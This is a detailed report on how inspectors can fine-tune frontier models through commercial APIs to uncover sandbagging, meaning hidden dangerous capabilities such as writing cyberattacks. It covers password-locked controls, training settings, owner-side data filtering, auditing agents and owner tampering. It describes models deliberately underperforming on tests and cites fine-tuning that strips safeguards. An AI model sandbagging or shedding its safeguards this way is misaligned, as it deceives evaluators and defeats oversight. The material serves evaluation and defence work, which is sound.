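OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it did the same for organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027.

OpenAI will also shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with every fine-tuned version of them, on 14 January 2027. An inspector who started a job just before the deadline for new jobs would have about a week to test the result, and nobody could repeat the test after the shutdown. OpenAI's fine-tuning guide still includes GPT-4.1 nano, but the company's *Deprecations* page gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of that model.

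The same date applied to fine-tuned versions of o4-mini. A customer noted in May, in the OpenAI developer forum discussion *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, that o4-mini was the only model available for reinforcement learning. Without o4-mini, the inspector has to rely on worked examples.

OpenAI never put its GPT-5 models on the public list for supervised fine-tuning. Its recommended replacement for GPT-4.1 is a GPT-6 model, so the models the public can fine-tune are well behind the ones OpenAI sells. Microsoft offered some customers extra time with older models, promising to keep training available for GPT-4o until at least the end of September 2026, but this doesn't help anyone who wants to fine-tune a newer model.

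Google and Amazon have not followed OpenAI, according to the software company Tessl, which reported that business customers could still fine-tune Gemini through Vertex AI and Claude through Bedrock. These services may not include the newest version of either model. When Amazon opened Claude to fine-tuning in 2024, it offered Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model of its generation. An inspector would need to check the exact version before relying on either service, because a low score from a small, old Claude implies very little about the latest one.

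### What evaluators' agreements include

An inspector who wants to fine-tune a frontier model will therefore probably need a special agreement with its owner. Companies have long given selected testers more access than the public. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside organisations early checkpoints and versions with fewer safeguards. Where necessary, it also agreed not to retain their data.

A version of the model with fewer safeguards can replace some of the fine-tuning, since the tester doesn't have to train the refusals away. It helps much less against sandbagging, because a model can still sandbag after it stops refusing. The owner also decides which safeguards to remove.

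Newer agreements let evaluators work inside the companies. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has begun to give a team from METR "employee-like access". Anthropic's employees train models, so the phrase could cover fine-tuning. But some employees may be able to read internal documents and query unreleased models without being allowed to start a training run. An inspector negotiating similar access should make sure the agreement explicitly includes fine-tuning.

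OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced in November 2026, covers pilots with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. The pilots deal with alignment, safeguards and monitoring, where the question is usually how a model behaves. The inspector instead needs to find out the most a model could do, and answering that depends more heavily on training.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of one of these pilots. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and can try some of their own tests. This access does not include fine-tuning. Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI may refuse, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined,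 so a refusal to allow fine-tuning would at least become public.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger and longer project. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, partly to investigate whether training encourages models to undermine the company's control over them. That requires a close look at OpenAI's own training, whereas an inspector using the fine-tuning API chooses the examples and runs a separate job.

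Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these pilots fall short of the pledge OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Transluce itself calls its access "not comparable" to that. Mowshowitz still welcomes the pilots, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them.

Deep access also doesn't guarantee that an inspector can show its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. An inspector's government would struggle to judge a low score if the owner redacted the number of examples and the training settings.

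### A research API

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) proposed a more standard solution, in which companies would offer approved researchers a "research API" with deeper access than commercial customers get, but without copies of the weights. The API could share the commercial service's infrastructure or run separately with stronger security.

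The proposal draws on 66 safety papers and interviews with 12 researchers. Nearly three-quarters of the papers on alignment involved fine-tuning, and none of the 19 relied on an API. Much of this work came from the companies themselves, whose staff didn't need an API, so the count alone is weak evidence that APIs were inadequate. The interviews are stronger evidence. Seven researchers, all from universities, said access was a major influence on which projects they took on. One said that a project about how models respond to fine-tuning could not go ahead without a practical way to fine-tune a model.

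Eight of the twelve complained about missing information. Some could not tell which model they were using or how an API's fine-tuning worked. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's behaviour to training from human feedback, then learned from several credible sources that the model had never had such training.

Each feature of their research API would help an inspector with a different problem.

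| Feature | What an inspector could do with it |
|---|---|
| Details of the model, including its version, size and training data | Judge whether it is the model of interest |
| Probabilities of output tokens, including tokens the researcher specifies | Compute the loss on private examples before and after training |
| Old versions that stay available | Repeat a disputed test |
| Supervised fine-tuning at a minimum, with details of the algorithm | Judge whether the training was strong enough |
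| Families of related models | Run the same training on a smaller or less heavily trained relative and compare |

Bucknall and Trager propose giving more flexible fine-tuning, including custom losses, frozen layers and reinforcement learning, to trusted researchers who can demonstrate a need. They argue that details of the fine-tuning algorithm may not be very sensitive, because they describe only what the owner adds to the base model. If that is right, owners could address FineTuneBench's complaint without revealing much sensitive information. OpenAI's service did offer supervised fine-tuning, but the request for stable versions was meant to prevent shutdowns like those in January.

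The main objection is that access helps dangerous capabilities spread. Even the outputs of a strong model can help someone train an imitation. Bucknall and Trager would therefore give each researcher only the access that a project needs, with confidentiality agreements for the more sensitive kinds. A board independent of the company's research could decide who qualifies, or a separate organisation could act as an intermediary between companies and researchers. Under any of these arrangements, an inspector from a rival state would struggle to qualify for the most trusted group unless a treaty or a regulator required the owner to admit it.

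Most of these protections guard the owner against the researcher. The inspector gets more information about the model and the training, but nearly all of it comes from the owner. A university researcher can usually accept that, because a company gains little by lying about its fine-tuning algorithm, but an owner with a dangerous capability to hide has much more to gain from lying.

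## What limits on training settings do to the result

Fine-tuning through an owner's API can produce a misleadingly low score even when the owner is honest. Commercial fine-tuning services restrict the training settings customers can choose, usually to control costs and to stop customers from damaging their models. If an inspector needs settings outside those limits, a capable model can fail because the training was too weak or because the permitted settings damaged it.

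### Training that is too weak

A made-up example shows how much the learning rate can matter. Suppose the model can write the attack but holds back, so that the odds of a proper attempt are about 1 in 3,000. The natural logarithm of those odds is −8. If each training step adds 0.03 to it, 375 steps bring it to

−8 + 375 × 0.03 = 3.25

which is a probability of 96%. At a tenth of the learning rate, each step adds only 0.003, and the probability ends up at 0.1%. All 200 attempts at the test server would then fail about four times out of five. Too few passes through the data would do the same harm, since 38 steps at the full rate leave the model in about the same place as 375 steps at a tenth of it.

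The inspector could still see progress in the loss, which fell from 8.0 to 6.9 in the weak run. If the loss is still falling when a run ends, longer training might have changed the score. An inspector who trusts the validation loss OpenAI reports can check for this.

The right learning rate varies with the task and the model. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues used a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ on tasks with long answers and a tenth of that on multiple-choice questions. The UK auditors in Taylor and colleagues' game set a separate rate for each model by hand, from 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.8 × 10⁻⁴, so that each model would get its one training question right about halfway through the run.

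Both sandbagging models had a learning rate 3.3 times that of the ordinary Llama model they came from. This may be chance, since there were only two models and the rates were hand-picked. It may also mean that a default chosen for an ordinary model is too low for a version that is hiding something.

An inspector can't simply copy a learning rate from a paper. Greenblatt and colleagues used an optimiser called Lion, which usually needs lower rates than more common optimisers, and an inspector may not know which optimiser a fine-tuning service uses. On OpenAI's and Google's services, the inspector can only set a multiplier on the company's default rate.

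Both studies also repeated small datasets many times. For datasets of *k* examples, with *k* below 256, Greenblatt and colleagues compared 256/*k*, 512/*k* and 1,024/*k* epochs and kept the one with the best average score over three runs. A model given only one example could therefore train on it 1,024 times. For larger datasets, they compared one, two and four epochs.

The inspector's plan of three epochs on 2,000 examples falls within that range, so the number of passes is probably not its weak point. An inspector with only ten examples would have more reason to worry. The sample job in OpenAI's guide leaves the settings to the service and trains for ten epochs. On a ten-line file, the model would see 100 examples, counting repeats, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues used at least 256.

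### Methods the service doesn't offer

A minimum file size does harm if an inspector with one excellent worked attack pads the file with nine poor ones, because poor demonstrations can hold the score down. Copying the good one ten times is better. Maximum sizes are harder to get around. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google Cloud limits a training example to 131,072 tokens and a file to one gigabyte. At roughly four bytes per token, 2,000 attacks of 100,000 tokens each would just fit. The inspector would have to split any attack that exceeds the per-example limit, and a model trained on the pieces might never learn to complete a whole attack.

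A service that returns only the final model hides any earlier peak in ability and makes it harder to train in stages. Greenblatt and colleagues often got high scores sooner by fine-tuning on a few middling demonstrations before starting reinforcement learning. But the best time to switch was earlier than one would choose from scores on validation problems. An inspector who received only the final model from the first stage would start the second with a model that had been fine-tuned for too long.

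Without a custom loss, the inspector can't give more weight to the parts of an example that matter most. If the decisive step takes up 60 tokens of a 3,000-token attack, the other 98% of the tokens dominate the usual loss. The inspector can partly work around this by moving the routine text into the prompt and leaving the decisive step as the answer, because the loss covers only the answer.

OpenAI uses direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train on pairs of better and worse answers. DPO has a setting called beta, which sets the penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour. A high beta could keep a sandbagging model close to that behaviour.

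The lack of reinforcement learning matters most when nobody can write good demonstrations. It matters less with models like those of Jang and colleagues, which resisted reinforcement learning but not supervised fine-tuning.

A service that offers only supervised training still allows expert iteration, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Greenblatt and colleagues had a model make 640 attempts per round, trained it on the best 64, and repeated this for 50 rounds. An inspector could grade the attempts on its own server, upload the best ones as an ordinary training file, and start each job from the previous job's model. The sample job in OpenAI's guide took about 15 minutes, so 50 would take about 13 hours, plus the time to generate 32,000 attempts. If no attempt succeeds at first, the inspector can train on the ones that got furthest.

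More sophisticated methods may need more skill than the inspector has. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but had trouble getting it to work. They had to compare three learning rates for DPO because it was sensitive to the learning rate in ways they could not easily predict.

The last limit is the number of runs, whether the owner sets a quota or the inspector runs out of money. If one in five combinations of settings would bring out the capability, an inspector who tries one at random has a 20% chance of finding it. Five tries raise the chance to 67%, and ten to 89%. Greenblatt and colleagues made about 4,000 training runs for their paper, using about 4,000 processor-hours. They used most of those runs to compare models and methods instead of searching for one good setting, but few inspectors could afford that many through a commercial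 service. Small searches have misled researchers before. The February 2026 paper *TamperBench* reports that resistance to fine-tuning has often proved weaker when others retested it.

### Training that does damage

An inspector who chooses the highest learning rate and the most epochs on offer to avoid weak training can also get a low score. In Taylor and colleagues' game, training against refusals lowered most scores, using about 4,000 examples, one epoch and three learning rates. The damage was a particular problem on capture-the-flag exercises and tic-tac-toe, where the model has to use tools.

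That is a bad sign for an inspector testing attacks on a server, because those attacks also require tools. A model that can no longer format a command correctly will fail every attempt, even if it can identify the flaw. The failure could also look like sandbagging, because Oak, the model that hid its capture-the-flag ability, often did so by writing "function" in its tool calls where the format required "name".

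Repetition doesn't have to cause damage, since Greenblatt and colleagues got good results from one example repeated hundreds of times. A high learning rate is riskier. The red team that built Oak found training unstable at higher rates, so it trained at a low rate for 38 hours. A service that limits job length could rule out such a long run.

Mixing ordinary conversations into the training data is a common way to protect a model's other abilities, but it did not fix the auditors' attempt to train away refusals. During the game, they dropped the conversations because adding them raised the score of a model they knew to be honest by 9%, which would have made sandbaggers harder to pick out. After the game, the researchers tried a different set of conversations and got about the same results as without any.

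The inspector can tell weak training from damaging training by testing the model before and after the run on ordinary programming tasks that use the same tools.

| Loss on the training examples | Score on ordinary programming tasks | Likely explanation of a low attack score |
|---|---|---|
| Barely falls | About the same | The training was too weak |
| Falls | Drops sharply | The training damaged the model |
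| Falls | About the same | The examples missed the task, or the model lacks the ability |

The last row does not rule out a bad choice of settings, because a model can learn to reproduce the examples without applying what they teach.

### Running the published procedures on a commercial service

The services can be compared by whether they allow the settings used in the two studies. Google Cloud lets customers set the number of epochs, the adapter size and a learning-rate multiplier, according to *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*.

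| | Greenblatt and colleagues | Taylor and colleagues | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest dataset | 1 example | 1 example | 10 lines | At least 100 examples recommended |
| Passes through one example | 256, 512 or 1,024 | 64 | No stated maximum | Set by the customer |
| Learning rate | Chosen by type of task | Chosen by hand for each model | Multiplier | Multiplier |
| Versions to choose from | 3 | 6, including the untrained model | Last 3 epochs | Intermediate checkpoints, on by default |

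An inspector could run most of the UK auditors' procedure on OpenAI's service. The auditors trained on one transcript for 64 epochs, one step per epoch, and tested the model after 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. OpenAI requires ten lines, so the inspector would upload ten copies of the transcript and set the batch size to ten. Each epoch would then be one step, as in the original, and if the service averages the loss over the batch, the gradient would be the same as for a single copy.

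OpenAI would delete the early checkpoints of a 64-epoch job, but the inspector can run five separate jobs of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 epochs. Together they would process about 3.7 million tokens for a 3,000-token transcript, a fifth as many as the inspector's main run. The shorter jobs would not exactly reproduce the deleted checkpoints if the service lowers the learning rate during a job, because a four-epoch job would then differ from the first four epochs of a longer one.

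The inspector can tune the learning rate even though it is undisclosed. The auditors chose their rates by watching when the model learned the training question, and the inspector can do the same by adjusting the multiplier.

Greenblatt and colleagues' procedure is harder to reproduce because they trained all the weights, while a customer of OpenAI or Google is probably training an adapter. Repeating the example 1,024 times would not be a problem, because the inspector could put 1,024 copies in the training file even if the service allowed only one epoch.

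Fireworks AI, a company that trains and hosts open-weight models, does publish a numerical cap of three million on the number of examples multiplied by the number of epochs. The inspector could therefore train on its 2,000 attacks for up to 1,500 epochs. Fireworks also lets customers set the learning rate itself and how it changes during the run. But an inspector could download an open-weight model and train it without such a service.

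So the documented caps on files and epochs would stop very little of what these researchers did. The undisclosed parts of the training are a bigger worry. Google's settings in FineTuneBench also looked adequate, yet Gemini learned almost none of the invented facts. OpenAI is closing self-serve fine-tuning, so inspectors have little time left to try this kind of training there.

### A positive control through the same interface

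The inspector can check whether the settings are adequate by trying them on a model with a known hidden ability. This positive control has to go through the same service as the real test.

The inspector picks a skill the model shows openly and that resembles the target, such as debugging a program with command-line tools. It then submits a training job that locks this skill behind a password. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their locked models for eight epochs. Of the examples with weak answers, 20% had no password and 80% had a wrong one.

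Next, the inspector runs its planned procedure on the locked model, using fresh examples without the password. The share of the hidden ability that it recovers is

R = (score after training − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If the locked model scores 20% without the password and 60% with it, and training brings the score without the password to 56%, then R is 36/40, or 90%. If R is close to zero, the procedure doesn't work on this service, and a low score in the real test is weak evidence about the model. Sometimes the control will fail even earlier because the service's training is too weak to install the lock, which is also a useful warning.

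Before relying on training with a single demonstration, the UK auditors similarly tested it on practice-game models whose secrets they already knew, and on an honest reference model. Taylor and colleagues have published the sandbagging models from their games, so inspectors can use them as controls on any service that accepts outside weights. OpenAI's service trains only OpenAI's models, so an inspector would have to build its own controls there.

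A few successful controls put only a loose upper limit on the procedure's failure rate. If the procedure works on 10 controls out of 10, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. In the running example, the training missed a hidden capability 5% of the time, and the inspector would need 59 successes without a failure to support that figure. If the failure rate is 26%, the probability of a hidden capability after a low score rises from the example's 2.2% to about 10%, even if the owner is honest.

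These figures also hold only if the model under inspection is no harder to unlock than the controls. A lock that the inspector installs with the service's own adapter is probably easy to unlock, for the reasons that apply to adapters generally. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their training made the hidden skill especially prominent, and that a naturally hidden skill may take more data to bring out. For both reasons, a failed control is stronger evidence than a successful one.

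### Stating the bound with its search budget

An inspector should report a low score together with the settings it tried. Suppose it runs 15 jobs on OpenAI's service, using five learning-rate multipliers and three random seeds for each, and trains for three epochs each time. OpenAI keeps the last three checkpoints, so this gives 45 models to test. The report could then read:

> Supervised training on 2,000 worked attacks yielded 45 checkpoints, none of which produced a working attack in 200 attempts each. The training runs used one to three epochs, learning-rate multipliers from 0.1 to 10, and three seeds, with no reinforcement learning. The owner did not disclose the optimiser, the base learning rate or the adapter's rank. The same procedure recovered at least 90% of a hidden skill in all 10 controls.

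The report should also say where in the allowed range the best multiplier fell. If the loss on held-out attacks was lowest at a multiplier of 1, higher and lower rates probably would not have helped. If it was lowest at 10 and the service allowed nothing higher, the owner's limit may have determined the result.

An inspector's upper bound is relevant if the inspector can search as widely as the feared misuser. No search is exhaustive, even with full weights, because there are endless combinations of data, losses and settings. An inspector using an API just leaves more of them untried. But if the service caps the inspector at three epochs and the misuser has stolen the weights, the bound leaves out options that the misuser could easily use.

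Full weights also let the inspector check whether more searching would help. The inspector can double the amount of training, widen the range of learning rates and add another method, then see whether the attack score or the controls improve. If the owner caps the training settings, the inspector may have to stop searching well before the results stop improving.

The search may not have to be very large. Greenblatt and colleagues used one learning rate for each type of task and three lengths of training, and with good demonstrations this was enough to recover most of what they had hidden. A score that stays the same across settings is weaker reassurance if the hidden ability returns only once training is strong enough to pass a threshold, as in Le and colleagues' experiments with sandbagging models. Ten settings below the threshold would all give the same low score, so the inspector should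 include at least one run strong enough to start damaging the model's other abilities.

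## What filtering the inspector's training data does to the result

An owner that runs the training can screen the inspector's data, and has good reason to, because customers can use a fine-tuning service to remove a model's safeguards. But if screening removes the best examples, good training settings can't make up for the loss. The model may then be weakly trained, and the inspector may mistake its low score for a lack of ability.

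### How owners screen fine-tuning jobs

An owner can reject the inspector's whole training file, drop some of the examples, add examples of its own, or block the trained model. Current providers document a version of each.

According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, a job fails before training starts if the data contains violent, sexual, hateful or self-harm content above a set severity. The customer gets a message naming the categories and pays nothing, but can't change the thresholds. OpenAI also rejects files, sometimes with less explanation. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer whose file OpenAI had called unsafe said it contained no disallowed topics and asked what had triggered the block.

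OpenAI also drops individual examples, at least when they contain pictures. OpenAI's *Vision fine-tuning* lists people, faces, children and CAPTCHAs (puzzles websites use to block bots) as grounds for excluding an image. OpenAI notifies customers of the exclusions. In the thread *We've added support for vision fine-tuning*, a customer who had uploaded manga drawings quotes a notice that OpenAI had skipped 13 examples because they showed faces and people. Google Cloud reports how many examples it dropped, but identifies and explains only some of them. The reasons it mentions are technical, such as too many tokens or an invalid image.

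Nova Forge, Amazon's service for customising its Nova models, lets customers mix their own training examples with Amazon's. Amazon's guide to the service includes a "responsible AI" category among the data on offer, and the customer sets the proportions. In one sample configuration, half of the training data is Amazon's and 1% of that half is responsible-AI data, or 0.5% of the total. An inspector could leave that category out. Amazon also applies a "robust adaptation method" to minimise changes to the model's built-in protections, which could be harder to avoid. If a model's reluctance to write attacks counts as one of those protections, the method would work against the inspector's training.

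Microsoft, like OpenAI, runs a safety check on the finished model. It simulates conversations with the model and logs only whether the customer may deploy it. Such checks can change over time. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, an OpenAI customer reports that a dataset that had passed before produced a model that failed when retrained with the same seed and settings. A reply said that OpenAI had since issued an update to prevent this. An inspector should therefore be careful about treating a blocked deployment as a measurement of the model.

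| Practice | Documented | Possible but undocumented |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting the whole file | Microsoft and OpenAI | |
| Dropping examples | OpenAI for some images, Google for technical faults, both with notice | Dropping dangerous text without notice |
| Adding the owner's safety data | Amazon, in proportions the customer sets | Adding it secretly |
| Blocking the trained model | OpenAI and Microsoft, naming the failed categories | |

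### Why filters are hardest on capability tests

A misuse filter screens examples by their content, and the examples most useful to an inspector can be identical to those a criminal would use. An inspector testing whether a model can write a working attack wants to train it on complete, working attacks, and a biology inspector wants laboratory protocols with the dangerous steps done correctly. The closer an example is to the capability being tested, the more the inspector needs it and the stronger the case for blocking it. Amazon's moderation of model outputs, for instance, has one category for weapons and dangerous activities and another for cybercrime and malware, which together cover much of what such inspectors test.

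Other customers with legitimate needs have run into the same problem. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) asked Microsoft for help after a fine-tuning job failed because the data contained 70 instances of violence. Removing them was no use because the model was meant to classify violent content. Ayala's organisation already had Microsoft's approval to modify the content filters on deployed models, but the training job still failed.

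### Training on harmless substitutes

If the filter blocks an inspector's attack examples, the inspector can train the model on something milder, such as finding bugs in ordinary programs or writing patches for known flaws. A low score on the dangerous task then means little unless training on the substitutes also affects that task. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics examples helped to unlock coding. But Oak, a model that had held back only on capture-the-flag exercises, still held back on them after training on reasoning and coding questions.

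A filter makes the unfavourable case more likely. A model that sandbags selectively would most plausibly do so on dangerous tasks, and the filter removes examples of those tasks.

In the running example, the probability of a hidden capability is 30% before the test. A low score reduces it to 2.2%, or only to 9.4% if there is a one-in-five chance that training on the substitutes doesn't carry over. A one-in-five chance of sabotage would have the same effect, so the low score is weakened as evidence just as much even if the owner is entirely honest.

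To estimate how likely the training is to carry over, the inspector can hide one permitted skill behind a password, train on a neighbouring skill, and see whether the hidden one returns. Some of these positive controls should hide a single narrow task and leave its neighbours alone, as Oak did. If only the models locked across a whole field recover, a low score in the real test is evidence that the model isn't holding back across the whole field, but the inspector still learns little about the one attack it was sent to investigate.

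### Sixteen examples submitted, four used

Silently dropping examples is worse than rejecting the file because the inspector doesn't know that anything is missing. Suppose it submits 16 worked attacks for 16 epochs, one example per step, which should make 256 steps. If the owner's filter removes 12 of the attacks, the model trains for only 64 steps.

The hypothetical model from the discussion of learning rates can write the attack but holds back. Its log-odds of a proper attempt start at −8 and rise by 0.03 with each useful step. Training on all 16 examples raises them to −0.32, while training on only the four that pass the filter raises them to −6.08. Those four may also be the mildest, perhaps showing how to read the software's documentation but not how to exploit the flaw. In that case, the training might not shift the log-odds at all.

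| Examples used | Success rate per attempt | Chance that all 200 attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 42% | Almost zero |
| Four full attacks | 0.23% | 63% |
| Four mild examples | 0.03% | 94% |

After 200 failures, the inspector would report that the model couldn't write a working attack even after training on 16 expert demonstrations. It would probably add that 16 should have been plenty, because one good demonstration has often unlocked a hidden skill in published experiments. If it used the usual 5% chance of missing a hidden capability, it would put the probability that the model has one at 2.2%. With four full attacks, the chance of missing it is 63%, which makes the probability about 22%. With four mild examples, the probability is about 30%.

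If the owner had rejected the file instead, the inspector would also be at 30%, but it would know that the training hadn't happened. It could report the refusal, ask for an exemption or look for other evidence.

If the owner wasn't trying to deceive anyone, the token count in the job's record might show that data was missing. At 3,000 tokens per example, the count would be 192,000 instead of 768,000. OpenAI's ten-example minimum would be no protection if the service counted the lines in the uploaded file before filtering them.

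### Screening by AI agents

Simple filters check examples one at a time, and they can both miss attacks and flag harmless examples. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, ran OpenAI's moderation tool on datasets that earlier researchers had used to attack fine-tuning services. It flagged nothing in most of them. In a dataset of ordinary helpful answers, it flagged 10.75% of the examples, including a rambling passage about death.

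They then built a more capable screener, an AI agent that investigates the whole job. The agent can read individual training examples, get a summary of the full dataset, and question the model before and after fine-tuning. It can also run code and test the model on a set of 330 harmful requests, which it can adapt to fit what it found in the data. It then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

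The agent audited eight attacks and five harmless jobs 20 times each. With all its tools and a threshold of 9, it caught the attack in 90 of 160 audits (56.2%) and wrongly flagged a harmless job in one of 100 (a 1% false-positive rate). Reading individual training examples caught 23.1% of attacks at the same false-positive rate, and the standard set of harmful requests caught 19.4%, so combining methods helped. When one agent reviewed the findings of ten others, it caught 49.4% of attacks with no false positives, using only the training examples and questions to the two models.

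Cost is unlikely to deter owners from auditing. An audit limited to reading examples and questioning the models cost about $1, compared with $120 for the average fine-tuning job in the study.

The 1% figure understates the problem for a legitimate evaluator. One of the five harmless jobs used a dataset on proteins and disease, which the agent tended to rate as risky because it mistook the data for false medical information. Another used insecure code written for teaching, and Egler and colleagues accept that someone could misuse the resulting model to obtain exploits. These two jobs were the closest in the set to the work of a biology or cybersecurity inspector.

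An inspector who submitted real attacks would fare much worse. The agent's instructions are to check whether the fine-tuned model refuses harmful requests and, if not, whether its answers are specific and convincing enough to do harm. The inspector is trying to produce a model that gives such answers, so the agent would be right to give the job a high score, and a false-positive rate doesn't measure this problem. Improving the agent would make it stop more inspectors, because they differ from criminals in who they are and what they will do with the model, and neither appears in the data.

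Screening could stop inspectors more reliably than attackers. At the 1% setting, the agent missed the attack in 44% of audits where the attack's designers had tried to make it look harmless. An inspector acting openly has no reason to disguise its training data. The screening model may also be unable to judge that data. Egler and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 because safeguards on the stronger Claude Opus 4 made it refuse to engage with material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

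### The owner sees the inspector's data

Even if every example passes the filter, the owner now has a copy of the data. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that discussions of outside access have focused on the owner's secrets and neglected the evaluator's.

They define the conflict with sets. Let P be the information that one side wants to keep private, and R the information that a side requires from the other. A mutual privacy problem exists when both of these hold:

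P_owner ∩ R_inspector ≠ ∅ and P_inspector ∩ R_owner ≠ ∅

The inspector needs to know which version of the model it is testing, but the owner may want to hide that. The inspector wants to keep its test questions and scoring methods private, but the owner may want to watch the test to make sure the inspector stays within the agreed limits. Meeting only the owner's needs makes the model safer to share but doesn't make the result any more trustworthy.

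Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in the company's cars detected the official test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, then changed how the emission controls worked. An AI company wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and keeps control of the model.

Fine-tuning reveals more to the owner than ordinary testing does. The 200 attempts at the test server reveal one task, but the training file contains many worked attacks, and anyone who reads it can see which kinds worry the inspector. An owner with something to hide could train the next version to fail on those kinds of attack, or to do badly whenever a prompt resembles the inspector's. An owner that wanted a high score, perhaps on a test of defensive skill, could train on the answers. For a government inspector, the examples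 may also be dangerous or secret, and sending them to a company in a rival country could give that country working attacks.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says in *Encryption of custom models* that it uses customers' fine-tuning data only for fine-tuning and does not distribute it to third parties. Microsoft says it doesn't store training data as part of its safety evaluations. Some companies offer not to retain data at all, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. The makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test had similar doubts when they tested OpenAI's o3, so they used a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set off the company's servers.

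One objection is that secrecy makes evaluations worse. After an early audit by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that an owner can give much of this help without seeing the test, by offering more information and deeper access. That is a good answer for an inspector that does its own training, but with ordinary API fine-tuning the owner's computers have to process the examples in readable form, whatever the owner has promised.

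### The owner's case for filtering

Owners have filtered fine-tuning data since it became clear how little data it takes to undo a model's safeguards. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with a wide range of harmful requests, including requests for malware, after being fine-tuned on ten examples for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on some ordinary datasets also weakened the safeguards, so checking the finished model can protect customers who weaken them by accident.

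Some risk remains even when the inspector is approved rather than an anonymous customer. A successful inspection leaves a model on the owner's servers that is unusually good at attacks, and someone who stole the inspector's password could use it. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator could deliberately misuse such access or carry what it has learned about one company's systems to another.

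These strong reasons to filter a public service are much weaker for an inspector's data, because the owner can instead control what happens to the trained model without weakening the training. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what the evaluator needs, and logs of who did what. An owner could also let the trained model run only against the inspector's test server and delete it by an agreed date.

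### Exemptions, records and confidential processing

The simplest remedy is for the owner to agree to switch off the filters for the inspector. Amazon already lets approved customers relax its moderation of some Nova models, including the category for cybercrime and malware, while keeping fixed controls such as those that protect children. Ayala's organisation had an exemption for a model's outputs but none for the training data. An inspector's agreement needs to cover every stage, including the file check, any removal of examples, any data the owner adds, the test of the finished model and the moderation of its answers.

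If the owner insists on keeping some filters, it could give the inspector a digitally signed record of what it used. The inspector would compute a checksum for each of its 16 examples before sending them. After the run, the owner would return the checksum of every example it trained on, the number of passes, and a description of anything it added. If only four checksums matched, the inspector would know which 12 examples were missing. It could then find out whether the filter had removed the full attacks and left the mild examples, and it could show the record to its government without revealing the attacks.

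Such a record should take little work to produce, since Google already reports the number of dropped examples and identifies some of them. But a signature proves only that the owner made the statement. A dishonest owner could sign a statement that it trained on all 16 examples when it used only four, though it would risk being caught in a written lie. The inspector could check for this by planting canaries, which are random facts added to the training data. If the model later recalls them, it was trained on them.

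The owner can still see the data with either an exemption or a record. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary that can see everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. The intermediary could screen the inspector's examples, confirm that all of them were used in training, and hide the attacks from the owner. This requires no new technology, but owners would have to give up some control, and two rival governments might struggle to find an intermediary they both trust.

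The alternative is to process the data where the owner can't read it, for example in a trusted execution environment. Bucknall and colleagues point to an early demonstration that used protected hardware for a private evaluation, but it only ran a benchmark and had to reveal the model's architecture to the evaluator. They knew of no work on a cryptographic guarantee that an API's operator isn't logging an evaluator's requests. Until such protections work for fine-tuning, an inspector using an ordinary API should assume the owner has seen the examples and write new ones for the next inspection.

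## How an owner could alter the training or swap the model, and what an inspector can detect

If the owner runs the training, it controls every machine between the inspector's file and the final score. Even if its filters let all the examples through, the owner could train the wrong model, weaken the training, or answer the test prompts with something other than the trained model.

### Changes at each stage

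*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) describes how a fine-tuning company could cheat a customer. A customer who ordered three epochs on 100,000 examples might get one epoch on 50,000. The company might start from a weaker model, switch to a cheaper one partway through, or serve the base model while charging for the fine-tuned one. It might also return stored answers to some requests instead of running the model. Such changes can be profitable, and the customer is unlikely to notice them from the finished model's accuracy.

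Each change invalidates one of the assumptions an inspector relies on when interpreting a low score. The table also includes changes that would raise the score.

| Stage | What the owner does | Premise it breaks | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Supplies an older, smaller or deliberately weakened model | The right model went into training | Down |
| Before training | Supplies a stronger model than the one it sells | The right model went into training | Up |
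| During training | Runs fewer steps, lowers the learning rate, or drops or alters examples | The requested training took place | Down |
| During training | Adds training on tasks like those in the test | The requested training took place | Up |
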